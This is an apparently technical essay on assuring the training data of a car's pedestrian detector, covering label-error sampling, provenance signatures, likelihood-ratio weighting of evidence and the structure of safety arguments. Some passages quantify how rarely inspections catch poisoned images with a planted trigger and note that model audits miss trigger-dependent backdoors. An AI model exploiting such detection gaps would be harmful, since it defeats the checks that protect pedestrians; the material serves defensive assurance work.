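KITTI's loose figure is high partly because its creators deliberately marked some areas as "don't care" and labelled nothing there. Even so, all four datasets would fail the claim that at most 1% of visible objects lack a correct label, under either count. If the image supplier says 99% of its labels are correct, the integrator should ask how it counted pedestrians nobody labelled. The integrator should also define "visible", for example by a minimum height in pixels that reflects the distance at which the car must react.

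Automatic tools find only some label errors. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports that at least 18% of KITTI's pedestrian annotations were missing or inaccurate, and that its own detection method missed up to 66% of the errors. It also warns that careless correction can add more errors than it removes. Inspectors can still use models to decide which images to check first. Among the ImageNet images that all 66 of Guo's main classifiers got wrong, 61% had a wrong label. The integrator could run several detectors over release 3 and inspect the images where they all disagree with the supplier's labels, but it should not use that selection to estimate the overall error rate.

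A second annotator helps only if the two make different mistakes. If each independently overlooks 10% of pedestrians, both will overlook 1%, but if both overlook the same small figures in dark clothing, the rate stays close to 10%. The way annotators settle conflicts also matters. AMLAS cites a study by Krause and colleagues in which three eye specialists labelled images of retinas. When the specialists settled their differences by adjudication instead of a majority vote, the same model's errors fell by 30%.

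Anyone who relabels a sample should not see the existing labels. Penquitt and colleagues found that on some datasets, annotators who saw a proposed label tended to accept it.

### The sampling calculation

Suppose the integrator draws 3,000 of the 400,000 images at random, inspects them and finds no defect. If a fraction *q* of all the images were defective, the probability of this result would be about

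(1 − *q*)³⁰⁰⁰

This probability falls to 5% when *q* is about 0.1%. The integrator can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that at most about 0.1% of the images are defective, or about 400 in 400,000. This upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the sample size.

For ordinary label errors, 0.1% would be an excellent result, better than the rate in any of the ten datasets that Northcutt and colleagues studied. For poisoning, it is much less reassuring, since 400 is more than the 250 documents that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The integrator can also ask how likely the sample is to include at least one of 250 poisoned images. Each poisoned image has a 3,000 in 400,000 chance of selection, or 0.75%, so the probability is about

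1 − (1 − 0.0075)²⁵⁰ = 85%

If the dataset had 10 million images, the same sample would include a poisoned one with a probability of only 7%.

The inspector must also recognise the poisoned image. If inspectors notice only 14% of images with altered pixels, roughly the rate Han and colleagues report, the probabilities fall sharply.

| | 400,000 images | 10 million images |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a sample of 3,000 includes at least one of 250 poisoned images | 85% | 7% |
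| Probability that an inspector also recognises at least one, at 14% each | 23% | 1% |
| Sample needed for a 95% probability of including at least one | about 4,800 | about 119,000 |

The upper bound changes in the same way. If inspectors recognise 14% of defects, a clean result on 3,000 images supports a bound of about 0.7%, or some 2,850 defective images, instead of 0.1%. The integrator can measure the recognition rate by secretly adding known defects to the sample and counting how many the inspectors report. It should add the kinds of defect it is concerned about, because a high recognition rate for wrong labels does not show that inspectors would recognise altered pixels.

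Real samples usually contain some errors. Suppose relabellers check 3,000 pedestrians and find 18 wrong or missing labels, a rate of 0.6%. The 95% upper bound is about 0.9%, which supports a claim that the error rate is at most 1%. With 24 errors, the measured rate is 0.8%, but the upper bound is about 1.1%, which doesn't support the claim.

How the integrator draws the sample matters as much as its size. If it samples 3,000 entries from the label file, it cannot find pedestrians the annotators missed, because those people have no entries. It should instead sample images and have someone mark every pedestrian in them. Errors in such a sample tend to cluster, since one crowded image at dusk may contain five missed people. A statistician should therefore adjust the bound, because a calculation that treats every pedestrian as independent would understate the uncertainty.

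### Coverage of the conditions of use

A random sample of release 3 can reveal wrong labels, but it is a poor guide to what the release lacks. For example, a sample of 3,000 images from a dataset recorded between March and October will not include a street in January. If the integrator sets aside 10% of release 3 for testing, the test images will lack the same conditions as the training images and repeat any consistent labelling errors, so the detector may score well despite both faults. The test images need to come from the places and seasons in which the car will drive, and AMLAS adds that the developers should not see the final verification data.

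To check coverage, the integrator needs a written list of operating conditions and a count of images for each combination. Five levels of light, six kinds of weather and five road types make 150 combinations. At 2,000 images each, that is 300,000 images, which release 3 can provide only if its images are spread almost evenly, and ordinary driving does not produce such a spread. Adding four types of clothing makes 600 combinations and raises the requirement to 1.2 million images, three times the size of the dataset.

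The integrator therefore has to choose which kinds of variation matter and defend the choice. According to AMLAS, most practical systems cannot have complete data, and developers should look for gaps systematically, record them, and explain why each is acceptable. A total of 400,000 training images does not justify the lack of Finnish winter data. The integrator could record more images in January or prohibit the car from relying on the detector in Finnish winter conditions. It could also generate artificial snow scenes, but AMLAS then requires an argument that the differences between simulation and reality do not matter.

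A dataset can include every condition on the list and still have gaps. If a child steps out from between parked cars in one image out of 5,000, release 3 contains only 80 examples. A dataset that reflects normal traffic may still have too few of the situations in which the detector matters most, and these can't be staged with real children. AMLAS therefore recommends that verification data concentrate on difficult conditions.

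### What provenance contributes to data quality

Provenance is indirect evidence about quality, but it can make the direct evidence cheaper to gather and easier to interpret.

A provenance attestation can rule out sources of data. If an integrator has good grounds to believe that all the images came from a supplier's 14 cars, it does not need to investigate expired web domains, and it can compare the cameras on those cars with its own. The exclusion fails if the attestation is wrong, for example because an export script also picked up a folder of downloaded images.

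Signed provenance records can also narrow down who could have tampered with the data. Suppose each car records a signed hash of every frame as it saves it, and the supplier delivers the frames without re-encoding them. If the hashes still match, nobody at the labelling company altered the pixels. This check is especially useful because inspectors are bad at noticing altered pixels. The labelling company could still have changed labels, but inspectors are much better at finding those changes. The hashes don't protect against someone with access to the car's software, or against an attacker who walked past the camera carrying the trigger symbol.

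Processing records can direct inspection to the riskiest items. A random sample of 3,000 images would include only about 45 of the 6,000 that a single annotator had labelled. If the records identify those 6,000, the integrator can check several hundred of them separately and, if necessary, have them all relabelled.

When someone discovers a problem in the training data, provenance shows which models are affected. Suppose an annotator admits in 2028 to having ignored people on scooters throughout July 2025. If the supplier recorded who labelled each image and when, it can list the affected files. The integrator can then search its training attestations for the digest of the release 3 manifest and find the detector from run 5127, along with any others trained on the same images. It would need the same list of detectors if the supplier withdrew the dataset. Without these records, it might have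 to suspect every model it had trained since the delivery.

Because their filters failed, Draganov and colleagues conclude that robust protection needs provenance combined with audits of both the whole dataset and the trained model. Their model audits sometimes revealed that an attack had occurred, but did worse when the planted behaviour depended on a trigger.

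## A worked calculation of evidential weight

A signature check, a supplier's statement and an outside audit can all count in favour of release 3, but they differ greatly in strength, and each is strong evidence for some claims and useless for others. An assessor can compare them using the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

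### Good's measure and Keynes's measure

Write P(E|C) for the probability of seeing evidence E if claim C is true. Good's measure of the weight of evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

Good(C, E) = log [ P(E|C) / P(E|not-C) ]

The weight of a piece of evidence is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby trace this measure to the codebreaking work of Alan Turing and I. J. Good in the Second World War. With base-10 logarithms, a ratio of 100 has a weight of 2. A ratio of 1 has a weight of 0 because the evidence is equally probable whether the claim is true or false. Evidence with a negative weight counts against the claim.

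Keynes's measure instead compares the probability of the claim after and before the evidence:

Keynes(C, E) = log [ P(C|E) / P(C) ]

Keynes's measure records how far the evidence moved the integrator's probability for a claim, so it depends on the starting probability. If the integrator starts at 0.90, the probability can rise only to 1, and the measure cannot exceed log₁₀(1/0.90), or about 0.046. Overwhelming evidence and moderately strong evidence then get nearly the same score. Good's measure has no such ceiling and does not require a starting probability.

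The denominator, P(E|not-C), usually matters more than the numerator. Favourable evidence is normally probable if the claim is true, say between 0.5 and 1, so varying the numerator within that range can at most double the ratio. But the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false might be 0.5 or 0.001, and that difference changes the ratio by a factor of 500. Authors tend to overlook the denominator because they are looking for reasons to believe the claim.

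Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle, which is whatever decides whether a program has passed a test. The developers validated their oracle against the previous version of a system, and the requirements have since changed slightly. The oracle would have done equally well on the old version whether or not it is sound for the new requirements, so without further information the validation has no evidential weight. The integrator would make the same mistake if it cited an audit of release 2's labels to support release 3 when a different company had labelled the new images.

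### Four likelihood ratios for release 3

All the probabilities in this table are invented, including the starting probability of 0.90 for each claim.

| Evidence and claim | P(E\|C) | P(E\|not-C) | Ratio | Good | Keynes | Probability of the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature verifies; integrity claim | 0.99 | 0.001 | 990 | 3.00 | 0.046 | 0.9999 |
| Signature verifies; data-quality claim | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.004 | 0.0004 | 0.901 |
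| Supplier's own statement; provenance claim | 0.95 | 0.40 | 2.4 | 0.38 | 0.026 | 0.955 |
| Favourable audit by a third party; provenance claim | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 | 1.26 | 0.043 | 0.994 |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

A probability of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. The supplier's statement multiplies these odds by 0.95/0.40, or 2.375, which gives odds of 21.4 to 1 and a probability of 21.4/22.4, or 0.955. The audit alone multiplies the original odds by 18, which gives odds of 162 to 1 and a probability of 0.994.

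The 0.001 in the first row covers the chance that a thief signs altered files with the supplier's key, or that a verification command skips a folder. The probability that somebody breaks SHA-256 is far smaller, so switching to a longer hash would leave the figure almost unchanged. Better protection of the key could reduce it.

The values in the second row, 0.99 and 0.98, differ because a supplier with careless annotators may also be slightly more careless with its keys.

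Relabelling a sample is much better evidence about data quality. Suppose the integrator relabels 3,000 pedestrians and finds at most 18 wrong or missing labels. The probability of such a result is about 0.96 if the true error rate is 0.4% and about 0.013 if the true rate is 1%, a ratio of roughly 75. Both probabilities come from a standard sampling formula instead of an expert's guess. Clustered errors would lower the ratio.

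### Which inputs matter

The next table shows the result of changing one input of the audit calculation at a time. "Remaining doubt" is the probability, after a favourable audit, that the provenance claim is false.

| Input changed | Ratio | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0.6% |
| P(E\|C) rises from 0.90 to 0.99 | 19.8 | 0.6% |
| P(E\|C) falls to 0.60 | 12 | 0.9% |
| P(E\|not-C) falls from 0.05 to 0.01 | 90 | 0.1% |
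| P(E\|not-C) rises to 0.20 | 4.5 | 2.4% |
| P(E\|not-C) rises to 0.50 | 1.8 | 5.8% |
| Starting probability falls from 0.90 to 0.50 | 18 | 5.3% |

An assessor with an hour to question these inputs should spend very little of it on P(E|C). About the audit, the assessor should mainly ask how often such an auditor would approve a false account.

In the Gujarat pollution audits, auditors under the ordinary system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, when 59% actually did. Even if every reported violation was real, auditors passed at least 52 of every 59 violating plants, so P(E|not-C) was at least 0.88. A favourable report therefore had a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.13 and would have raised a probability of 0.90 only to 0.91. The figure of 0.05 in the first table is reasonable only for an audit with much better safeguards.

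The starting probability also has a large effect on the result, although it doesn't measure the strength of the evidence. An author who starts at 0.99 and cites only the supplier's statement ends at 0.996, a higher probability than a colleague reaches by starting at 0.90 and commissioning an audit. The author should therefore report the likelihood ratio separately and justify the starting probability from other information. If the integrator's initial confidence already rests on the supplier's statement, multiplying by the ratio for that statement counts it twice.

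It can help to break a denominator into the different ways in which the claim could be false. Suppose that in 35% of cases where the supplier's account is false, the supplier has made a mistake without noticing, as with the export script that picked up the wrong folder. It then signs the statement as readily as if it were true, with a probability of 0.95. In the other 65%, the supplier knows that the account is false and signs anyway with a probability of 0.10. Together, these give

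0.35 × 0.95 + 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.40

If the supplier never lied, the total would fall only to 0.33, and the ratio would rise from 2.4 to 2.9. But if better internal checks meant that only 5% of false accounts went unnoticed, the total would fall to 0.14 and the ratio would rise to 6.7. With these inputs, the integrator would gain more from asking how the supplier finds its own mistakes than from seeking further assurances of its honesty.

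The calculation can also run backwards. To go from 0.90 to 0.99, the integrator needs a ratio of 11. If P(E|C) is 0.90, P(E|not-C) can be at most about 0.08. The assessor then only has to decide whether the auditor would approve fewer than one false account in 12, which is easier than defending an exact figure.

### A second signature from the same pipeline

Suppose the supplier's release pipeline issues a second signed document, a data sheet that repeats "two annotators per image". Multiplying the odds by 2.375 again would overstate the evidence, because the data sheet only repeats a claim already counted. The probability of the provenance claim would rise from 0.955 to 0.981, and ten signed copies of the same sentence would take it to 0.99998.

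Bloomfield and Rushby derive a formula that shows the error. If E₁ is the evidence already accepted and E₂ is the new evidence, then

P(C|E₁ and E₂) / P(C|E₁) = P(E₂|C and E₁) / P(E₂|E₁)

The left side is the factor by which the new evidence raises the probability of the claim. It is large only if E₂ would be surprising to someone who knew about E₁ but not whether the claim was true. In their example of software testing, another success is no surprise after many successful tests, so developers should look for a different kind of evidence, such as automated analysis of the source code.

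The data sheet is no surprise either, because the pipeline copies its text from the same record as the first statement. If the record is right, the sheet appears with a probability of, say, 0.99. If the record is wrong, the probability is 0.98. P(E₂|E₁) is the average of these figures, weighted by the current probabilities of 0.955 and 0.045:

0.955 × 0.99 + 0.045 × 0.98 = 0.9896

The factor is 0.99/0.9896, or about 1.0005. The second signature raises the probability from 0.9553 to 0.9557.

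If the auditor worked from the annotators' original records, an audit after the first statement has a factor of about 1.04. The factor is close to 1 because the claim is already probable, but the audit still cuts the remaining doubt from 4.5% to 0.3%. If the auditor relied mostly on the supplier's project plan, P(E₂|not-C and E₁) might be 0.50 instead of 0.05, and the doubt would fall only to 2.5%.

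To find such dependence, the author can ask what single failure would make both items misleading. For two signatures, that failure might be a stolen account, a compromised build platform that both share, or one wrong entry in a database. A customer who verified the attestations on all 84 malicious TanStack packages would have had hardly any more evidence about the pipeline than one who verified a single package.

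### The case against quantified confidence

Researchers have proposed ways to calculate confidence in an assurance argument's top claim from confidence in the evidence below it. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 such techniques for NASA. They tried to reproduce each technique's published example, then altered the example and checked whether the result still made sense. Nine of the 12 techniques gave an implausible result in at least one case. Graydon and Holloway could not fairly test the other three, because two had no worked example that they could replicate and the third had an unsuitable one. Bloomfield and Rushby later wrote that all 12 had failed, which overstates the finding.

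One technique used Dempster–Shafer theory, which scores belief in a claim separately from uncertainty about it. Graydon and Holloway applied it to an argument that covered 21 hazards and made the evidence for one of them strongly unfavourable. The score for the claim that developers had dealt with every hazard fell only from 0.801 to 0.765, and the technique still rated the argument acceptable. When they then described 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what was known about it, the score dropped to 0.079.

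In another technique, reducing confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. With a method that behaved like this, 20 successful hash checks could keep overall confidence high despite a failed search for poisoned images.

Graydon and Holloway also object that nobody has trustworthy data on how strongly most kinds of evidence support most kinds of claims. The objection applies to the 0.40 and 0.05 in the provenance calculation. A reader may trust "0.994" more than "very likely", although both rest on the same guess.

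The proposers had done little to show that their techniques were accurate. In one experiment, 31 master's students assessed sample arguments, but the researchers apparently used the students' answers both to set the technique's parameters and to test it. In a survey about another technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments, but the survey did not measure accuracy. Graydon and Holloway concluded that there was no plausible justification for relying on any of the techniques to decide whether to deploy a critical system.

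### Bloomfield and Rushby's reply and their new method

Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the techniques failed because people used them to judge whether an argument was sound and measure how strong it was at the same time. In their approach, people first check that every claim follows from its subclaims and that the evidence is adequate. An argument with a badly supported claim about one hazard fails this review, so nobody calculates a number for its strength.

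In a note dated August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending two of their earlier formulas for general use. The "product" method multiplies the confidence in all the subclaims. The "sum of doubts" method adds up the doubts, where doubt is 1 minus confidence. Both give very low confidence for large arguments. With 100 subclaims at 99% each, the product method gives 37% and the sum of doubts gives zero. Deleting a branch of the argument, along with its evidence, can also raise the result.

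*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) presents the replacement, which treats each subclaim as removing some of the ways the parent claim could be false. The right formula depends on how those ways are divided among the subclaims. The table uses the paper's example of three subclaims with confidence of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and adds a possible use for release 3.

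| Relation between the subclaims | Calculation | Result | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One removes every doubt that the others remove. | The largest value | 0.90 | Several signatures from one pipeline |
| They remove doubts about the same claim independently. | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 0.997 | Three separate checks for poisoned images |
| Each covers a different part of the problem. | Average, here with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.865 | Label accuracy by day, at dusk and at night |
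| Each depends on the success of the one before. | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 | The record of recording, filtering and labelling |
| Old product method | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 0.612 | |
| Old sum of doubts | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 0.55 | |

In the fourth row, 0.89 and 0.95 are the confidence in the second and third subclaims given that the earlier ones are true.

The choice of row can matter more than the inputs. If an author treats three signatures from one pipeline as independent, the doubt falls from 10% to 0.3% without any new information. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore add a side claim that the chosen relation is correct, and multiply the result by the confidence in that claim.

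This last step can be too severe. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence and code analysis gives 90%, which combine to 99.5% if the two are independent. With 90% confidence in the side claim that they are diverse and independent enough, the figure drops to 89.5%, which is less than testing alone gives. If only their independence is in doubt, that result can't be right, because an assessor could ignore the code analysis and keep the 95%. The formula in the first row would give 95% here, and is a safer choice when nobody can show independence.

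Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their new method avoids Graydon and Holloway's main counterexamples. Their defence depends partly on the human review, since they accept that their formulas, too, are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. It also depends on sensible weights. Averaging two subclaims at 95% and 50% gives 72.5%. If an author splits the first into ten subclaims at 95% each, the simple average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, but an integrator could easily do the same by accident, for instance by listing ten kinds of daytime road separately and all night driving as one item. The integrator can prevent this by giving day and night fixed weights before dividing either of them.

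The reply answers the counterexamples better than the demand for evidence, since Bloomfield and Rushby do not report a trial in which assessors who used the method made more accurate judgements. However, they recommend only a modest role for the numbers. They keep logical review and the search for defeaters as the main tests, and use the numbers to compare arguments and decide where more work is worthwhile.

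Other researchers are still trying to calculate confidence for whole arguments. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) proposes a method that tracks belief, disbelief and uncertainty through every element of an argument. It illustrates the method with a simple example, the kind of support Graydon and Holloway considered insufficient.

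### Experience with frontier AI and in industry

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied the two older formulas to part of an argument that an AI system posed no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. To reach 95% confidence in the main claim of this fragment, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each of its components, though there were only seven. They doubted that anyone could justify such figures for claims about future events, and expected this to be even harder for a complete argument.

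Bloomfield and Rushby's change of method does not remove this difficulty. They recalculated confidence in one claim from the study, that the developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The developer would have to detect a new kind of attack, revise the safety case, and then take the system offline. Barrett and colleagues had estimated confidence in these steps at 48%, 81% and 56%. Because each step depends on the one before, multiplying these figures is correct even under the new method, and the result is still only 22%.

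To make the inputs less subjective, Barrett and colleagues had language models act as a panel of experts. They describe this approach as reproducible, but reproducible estimates may still be wrong. Graydon and Holloway point out that a method that always reported "medium confidence" would be perfectly repeatable. Barrett and colleagues found credible numbers hard to obtain, but found that trying to produce them could improve the safety case.

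Practitioners mostly use other methods. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. The interviewees' most common methods were peer review, looking for defeaters and comparing the case with checklists. According to Barrett and colleagues' summary of the interviews, 13 of the 19 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. That person had used Bayesian networks, which model how uncertain facts depend on one another, and had found that experts could give useful estimates for them.

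The interviewees came from the researchers' own professional networks, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field. Their preference suggests that many reviewers will distrust a case supported mainly by a calculated percentage, but it does not show that peer review gives more accurate results.

### When a verbal scale is enough

Bloomfield and Rushby offer a scale that lets experts answer in words, with a number attached to each answer:

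| Answer | Number |
|---|---|
| Certain | 1.0 |
| Very confident | 0.99 |
| Confident | 0.9 |
| Neutral | 0.5 |
| Surprised | 0.1 |
| Very surprised | 0.01 |

For each item of evidence, the assessor answers two questions: how confident would you be of seeing this if the claim were true, and how surprised would you be to see it if the claim were false? Possible answers for release 3 are:

| Evidence and claim | If true | If false | Ratio |
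|---|---|---|---|
| Signature; integrity | Very confident | Very surprised | 99 |
| Signature; data quality | Very confident | Very confident | 1 |
| Supplier's statement; provenance | Confident | Neutral | 1.8 |
| Third-party audit; provenance | Confident | Surprised | 9 |

The ratios differ from the earlier ones by up to a factor of ten, but the ranking of the evidence is the same. A verbal assessment is therefore enough to show that the signature is irrelevant to data quality and that the audit is stronger evidence than the supplier's statement. It is also enough when every plausible ratio leads to the same decision. For most attestations, an invented numerical estimate would add no useful information.

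The author still needs to define the words. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the planning of the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, when people understood "fair chance" differently. They also cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious concerns about a seal in cold weather. A short reason protects against both mistakes, such as "We would be surprised by this audit result if the supplier had skipped the second pass, because the auditor compared 500 randomly chosen records with the payroll."

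Numbers are worth the effort when they come from measurement, such as the error rate in a relabelled sample or the share of planted defects that inspectors found. They are also necessary when the claim contains a number. In that case, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend putting the probability into the claim and supporting it within the argument. For example, an assessor can check the claim "At most 1% of visible pedestrians lack a correct label, with 95% confidence" against the sample.

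## Writing the argument and recording what remains uncertain

The integrator now has a verification log, a supplier's statement, relabelling results and a count of images by driving condition. To use them in a safety case, the integrator has to link each one to a claim it supports and record what is still unknown.

### A faulty fragment and its repair

Suppose the first draft of the argument about the training data looks like this:

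```
CLAIM       Release 3 is suitable for training the pedestrian detector.
  CLAIM     The images are clean, correctly labelled and representative.
    EVIDENCE   Signature on the manifest verified, 9 March 2026
```

The evidence is genuine but irrelevant to the quality of the images. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, distinguishes between trustworthy evidence, which is free from flaws, and appropriate evidence, which is adequate for the claim it supports. The verification log is highly trustworthy but entirely inappropriate for this claim. Hawkins and colleagues observe that trustworthiness is generally easier to argue than appropriateness, so an author can easily write three pages about the verification program and the supplier's key without noticing that the log is under the wrong claim.

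The repair takes four steps:

1. Move the log to a separate integrity claim.
2. Mark the data-quality claim as undeveloped. GSN has a symbol for this, a small diamond under the node.
3. Split "clean, correctly labelled and representative" into claims that a test could contradict, and attach the results of those tests.
4. Ask what else must be true for the top claim to follow, and add it as a side condition.

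### The repaired fragment, node by node

In the repaired version, C marks a claim, S a side condition, E an item of evidence and A an assumption. The details are invented.

```
C1  The data that shaped the detector from run 5127 are adequate
    for the conditions in Operating Conditions, version 4.

C2  INTEGRITY: Run 5127 trained on the 400,001 files of release 3,
      byte for byte as the supplier signed them.
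        E1   Verification log, 20 April 2026, just before the run
        E2   Storage log: files read-only until the run ended
        E3   List of every file that the run opened
        E4   Contract clause naming the supplier's signing account
        A1   On 20 April 2026, no published attack made it practical
             to forge this signature or match a SHA-256 hash.
        A2   Only the supplier's authorised staff could use the account.

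  C3  PROVENANCE: The supplier's own 14 cars recorded every image in
      the three named cities between March and October 2025.
        E5   The supplier's signed statement
        E6   500 random images compared with position logs and maps

  C4  DATA QUALITY: Release 3 meets Data Requirements, version 2.
      C4.1  Relevance: the cameras match those on the integrator's car.
        E7   Comparison of camera models, heights and settings
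      C4.2  Completeness: at least 2,000 images show each listed
            combination of light, weather and road type.
        E8   Count of images by combination
      C4.3  Accuracy: at most 1% of visible pedestrians lack a
            correct label.
        E9   Relabelling report: 18 errors among 3,000 pedestrians
      C4.4  Balance: children, wheelchair users and people in dark
            clothing appear in the required numbers.
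        E10  Count of pedestrians by group
      C4.5  Poisoning: no planted images would make the detector
            ignore a pedestrian.
        E11  Inspection of 3,000 random images and software searches,
             with no finding

  S1  Data Requirements, version 2, are strict enough for these
      conditions.
        E12  Report justifying the requirements
  S2  No other data made the detector unsafe.
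        E13  Backdoor tests on the pretrained weights, with no finding
```

C1 applies to one training run and one version of the operating conditions, so it no longer applies if either changes. It covers only training data, while the equivalent claim in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* also covers the data for testing and final verification. A complete safety case would need similar fragments for both. A bug that resizes images without moving the labels would not make C1 false, because the data would still be adequate. The argument about the training program has to cover that bug.

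The verification log alone cannot establish C2, which is about what the run read. An old label cache would not show up in E1 but would appear in E3. A1 and A2 are explicit assumptions. If the supplier describes how it protects the signing account, the integrator can turn A2 into a claim with its own evidence.

C3 leaves out double annotation, although the supplier's statement mentions it. The relabelling report measures accuracy directly, so the argument does not need to establish how many people labelled each image. Deleting an unnecessary claim takes much less work than supporting it. The claim about the cars has to stay because inspection cannot rule out a small number of planted images, so the argument relies partly on knowing where the images came from.

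The layout of C4 has a published precedent in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for the machine-learning part of a pedestrian emergency-braking system. That safety case has a separate subclaim for each of the four AMLAS headings, and each subclaim is supported by its own section of a data validation report. Another report justifies the data requirements, as E12 does here.

S1 is needed because data can meet requirements that are too weak. S2 is needed because the detector started from weights pretrained on other data. A reviewer can test the whole structure by assuming that C2, C3, C4, S1 and S2 are true and trying to describe how C1 could still be false. If the reviewer succeeds, a condition is missing.

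### A safety argument with a separate confidence argument

The fragment mixes claims about the detector's data with reasons for believing those claims. Hawkins and colleagues argue that such mixing makes safety cases long and hard to review, because writers include anything that might bear on safety. They propose two linked arguments. The safety argument contains only claims about the system, its parts and their properties, and everything in it must have a direct role in the causal chain leading to a hazard. The confidence argument gives the reasons for believing the safety argument.

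The two meet at assurance claim points, which GSN authors draw as small black rectangles on the links between nodes. Each point marks one of three kinds of assertion:

| Assertion | Example from the fragment | Question for the confidence argument |
|---|---|---|
| Inference: these subclaims are enough for the parent claim. | C4.1 to C4.5 are enough for C4. | Does Data Requirements, version 2, contain anything that the five subclaims omit? |
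| Context: this background information is right for the argument. | Operating Conditions, version 4, describes where the car will drive. | Has anyone compared it with the countries where the car will be on sale? |
| Solution: this evidence is enough for the claim. | The relabelling report supports C4.3. | Did the relabellers mark every pedestrian without seeing the existing labels? |

At each point, the confidence argument must give grounds for the assertion, show that the author has looked for assurance deficits, and explain why those that remain are acceptable. An assurance deficit is any gap in knowledge that prevents total confidence. Hawkins and colleagues compare deficits to blind spots. The missing evidence might support or contradict the claim, so the author should ask how likely it is to be unfavourable.

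Their pattern for accepting a deficit requires showing that unfavourable evidence is sufficiently unlikely to exist, that the rest of the argument depends very little on the point, or both. In their example, an insulin pump's safety argument relies on a design document that a fault in the word processor could have corrupted. They accept this deficit because nobody has reported such faults and because tests of the finished pump would reveal an error in the document.

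A strict author would move most of the cryptographic evidence into the confidence argument, since a matching hash is not a property of the car. There, the evidence would show that the images the integrator relabelled are the same ones that trained the detector. Without that link, the relabelling report might describe a different dataset.

SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) develops this approach and reduces the work involved by requiring claim points only for assertions that are critical, unusual or hard to demonstrate confidence in. In the fragment, S2 and the poisoning claim clearly qualify. The guidance also adds a conformance argument, where the author records why they believe a product meets a standard. The claim "The training platform meets SLSA Build Level 3" belongs there. SCSC cautions that conformance alone never makes a compelling case, so the author still has to explain how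 the platform's isolation of jobs supports C2.

### As confident as reasonably practicable

No integrator can close every deficit, because there is always another test to run. Hawkins and colleagues therefore ask those writing an argument to show that their effort on each deficit reflects its risk. Safety engineers call this standard "as confident as reasonably practicable", or ACARP. The name comes from the British principle that organisations must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". They must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. By analogy, the integrator should obtain missing evidence unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to what it could contribute to safety.

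The decision requires estimates of how likely the claim is to be false, what that would mean for a hazard, and how much doubt the new evidence would remove. With invented costs, the integrator might decide as follows:

| Possible step | Cost | What it would achieve | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the random seed for every future run | Almost nothing | Closes one route for planting a backdoor during training | Do it. |
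| Audit the double-annotation records | €30,000 | Establishes how many people labelled each image, which the argument does not need to know | Leave it. |
| Inspect 34,000 images for altered pixels | €68,000 | Gives a 95% chance of recognising at least one of 250 altered images, if inspectors notice 14% of those they see | Require the supplier's cars to sign each frame in the next release instead. |
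| Record on 60 more nights | €90,000 | Shows the detector many more streets and people in the dark | Do it, and restrict night use until then. |

The most expensive step goes ahead because poor detection at night leads directly to a collision. The cheaper audit would hardly change anyone's confidence in the detector.

ACARP helps to decide whether to look for more evidence, but it does not make an unsupported claim acceptable just because support would be expensive. The integrator then has to mitigate the deficit in another way. Hawkins and colleagues list four: change the system's design, limit how people use it, add an independent source of evidence to the safety argument, or strengthen the confidence argument. For example, adding a separate radar that can trigger braking changes the design so that the car depends less on the detector.

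The principle also has a weakness, because the integrator weighs its own costs against risks to pedestrians. The integrator should therefore record the cost estimate and who made the decision, so that an assessor can challenge both.

### Doubts recorded as defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby set a more demanding standard in Assurance 2.0. The subclaims and side conditions must together guarantee the parent claim, and there must be no remaining credible doubt that could change the decision. They record doubts in the same diagram as the claims.

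A doubt can start as vaguely as "I think there is something wrong here", with an arrow to the relabelling report. Someone then investigates and sharpens it into a defeater, such as "The relabellers could see the supplier's labels", which would have made them more likely to agree with those labels. The investigation can end in three ways:

- The integrator refutes the defeater. The labelling tool's settings log shows that the existing labels were hidden throughout. C4.3 stands, and the defeater stays in the file for future reviewers with the same question.
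- The integrator sustains the defeater. The log shows that the labels were visible, so the integrator must repeat the work or weaken C4.3.
- The integrator accepts the defeater as a residual doubt. The log is missing for one afternoon, when the team relabelled 40 of the 3,000 pedestrians. The integrator judges the effect insignificant and records why.

A sustained defeater leaves the claim unsupported but doesn't show that it is false. If the relabellers saw the old labels, the true error rate might still be below 1%, but the report no longer establishes that. An open defeater has the same effect until somebody investigates it.

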